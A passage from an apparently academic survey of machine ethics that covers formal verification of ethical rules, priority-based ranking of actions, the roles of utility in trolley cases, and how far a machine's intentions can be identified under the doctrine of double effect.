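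This verifies the implementation but not the laws, so Dennis and Fisher also check particular scenarios. For the smart home, they tried to verify that it always evacuates its occupants when there is a fire, day or night. Such checks can expose a bad principle or a bad model, but only in scenarios that someone thought to specify.

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) builds on the ranking of plans and describes two other recent projects. Priya and Rao (2025) combine deontic and temporal operators to specify fairness and explainability, and use theorem provers to check a loan-prediction system and COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Ghosh and Smith (2026) classify a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use a model checker to check its behaviour, including when its surroundings change.

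Drechsler and Plump propose using formal ethical checks throughout an AI system's training instead of only afterwards. So far they have a small C program that compares actions. Each ethical property has a priority, for instance 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. The program finds the highest priority at which two actions violate different numbers of properties and ranks the action with fewer violations there as better. If an attacker asks where someone is, lying violates truthfulness and telling the truth endangers a life, so the program ranks lying as better. It needs no special exception for attackers, and its output still records the lie as a violation. If two actions tie at every priority, the program reports that the ethical model does not settle the choice.

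The program counts violated properties rather than victims, so an action violates the protection of life once whether it endangers one person or a thousand. Designers can also mark a property as hard, which places it above all priorities. Drechsler and Plump do this for non-discrimination, and their example is a discriminatory action that would avoid a minor inconvenience. But under their comparison rule, the program would also reject a discriminatory action that saves a life if the alternative is to let someone die without discriminating. A hospital might want that order, but it should know about this consequence before marking the property as hard.

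The program also relies on the description it receives, so it would approve a manipulative message labelled as honest advice.

### Three roles for utility

Utility plays one of three roles in these systems:

- **Source of duties.** The agent ought to do whatever has the best consequences. Jeremy works this way, as do the dominance ought and the expected ought.
- **Necessary condition.** An action needs enough net benefit to be permissible, but must pass other tests too. This is its role in the doctrine of double effect.
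- **Tie-breaker.** Rules exclude some actions, and utility selects among the rest, as in the Pac-Man supervisor and the constrained policies for the drone.

The trolley cases show how they differ, including a version where pushing P3 would save a thousand people. The comparison assumes that the program correctly recognises P3's death as a means when he is pushed.

| Role of utility | Switch: kill one, save two | Push: kill one, save two | Push: kill one, save a thousand |
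|---|---|---|---|
| Source of duties | required | required | required |
| Necessary condition (double effect) | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Tie-breaker after a ban on all killing | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Tie-breaker after a ban on harm as a means | selected | forbidden | forbidden |

When utility is only a necessary condition, the agent may still lack guidance. Suppose a trolley is heading for five people, and the agent can divert it to a track with one person or to a track with three. Both diversions save lives on balance and kill only as a side effect, so the doctrine of double effect permits both, although one kills two more people than the other. If utility also serves as a tie-breaker, the agent diverts the trolley to the track with one person. A designer can combine the two roles by using double effect to exclude actions and utility to choose among those that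 remain.

A tie-breaker on its own has the opposite weakness: it selects the best permitted action without checking whether the benefit justifies the harm. If the rules forbid the harmless options and leave two harmful ones, the agent will do the less harmful one even if neither achieves anything worthwhile. Double effect would permit neither. But the smart home shows the drawback of this strictness, since an agent with no permissible action still does something, even if it only stands still.

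The last column is the hardest case for prohibitions. Many people who would refuse to push one man to save two would hesitate to refuse if pushing him would save a thousand. Some philosophers accept a threshold above which harming someone as a means becomes permissible. In a program, this amounts to giving such harm a large but finite penalty. If using a person's death as a means counts as much as 100 deaths, pushing is wrong to save two people and right to save a thousand. The duty then derives from utility again, with an extra term for how the harm comes about. The designer has to pick the number, and near the threshold one more person at risk determines whether the machine may kill. An absolute ban avoids that choice, but the machine would then let the thousand die.

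### Attributing intentions to a machine

One objection to automating double effect is that the doctrine refers to the agent's intentions, and a machine may have none, or none that anyone can identify. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars with the same utilities and available actions, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. Each has to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. Only the car without this preference complies with the doctrine, so the program needs information about intentions, which the utilities do not contain.

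One also cannot treat whatever has high utility as intended. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore require access to a system's intentions and prohibitions. This is easy for a planner with an explicit goal, since the goal is what it intends. A system that reveals only its actions cannot be verified, and if a system reports its intentions in words, one has to trust the report. The guarding gun also needs access to the intentions of the person holding it.

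In the trolley simulations, the intentions come from the axioms. The programmers entered an obligation to save P1 and P2, and a rule of the calculus says that if an agent has an obligation and believes it does, it intends to fulfill it. F3b then holds because nobody entered an intention to kill P3. HERA's designers likewise list the intended consequences of each action. These entries describe what the designers want the machine to aim at, which may differ from what a trained policy aims at.

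A designer could drop the intention clauses and keep F2 and F4, which need only utilities and a causal model. The trolley verdicts would not change, because F4 alone distinguished the cases. The two cars would then get the same verdict, which seems acceptable for this one decision, since the same dog dies and the same person lives. The second car is dangerous because it would also hit dogs when no person is at risk. F2 would forbid that, since no benefit would outweigh the harm.

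Engineers can use the same difference to look for intentions without querying the machine. They can put the car in a simulation where it could miss both the person and the dog. If it still hits the dog, the dog's death was not just a side effect of saving the person. Such tests work on systems whose inner workings nobody understands, but they reveal only aims that the car can pursue in the simulated situations.
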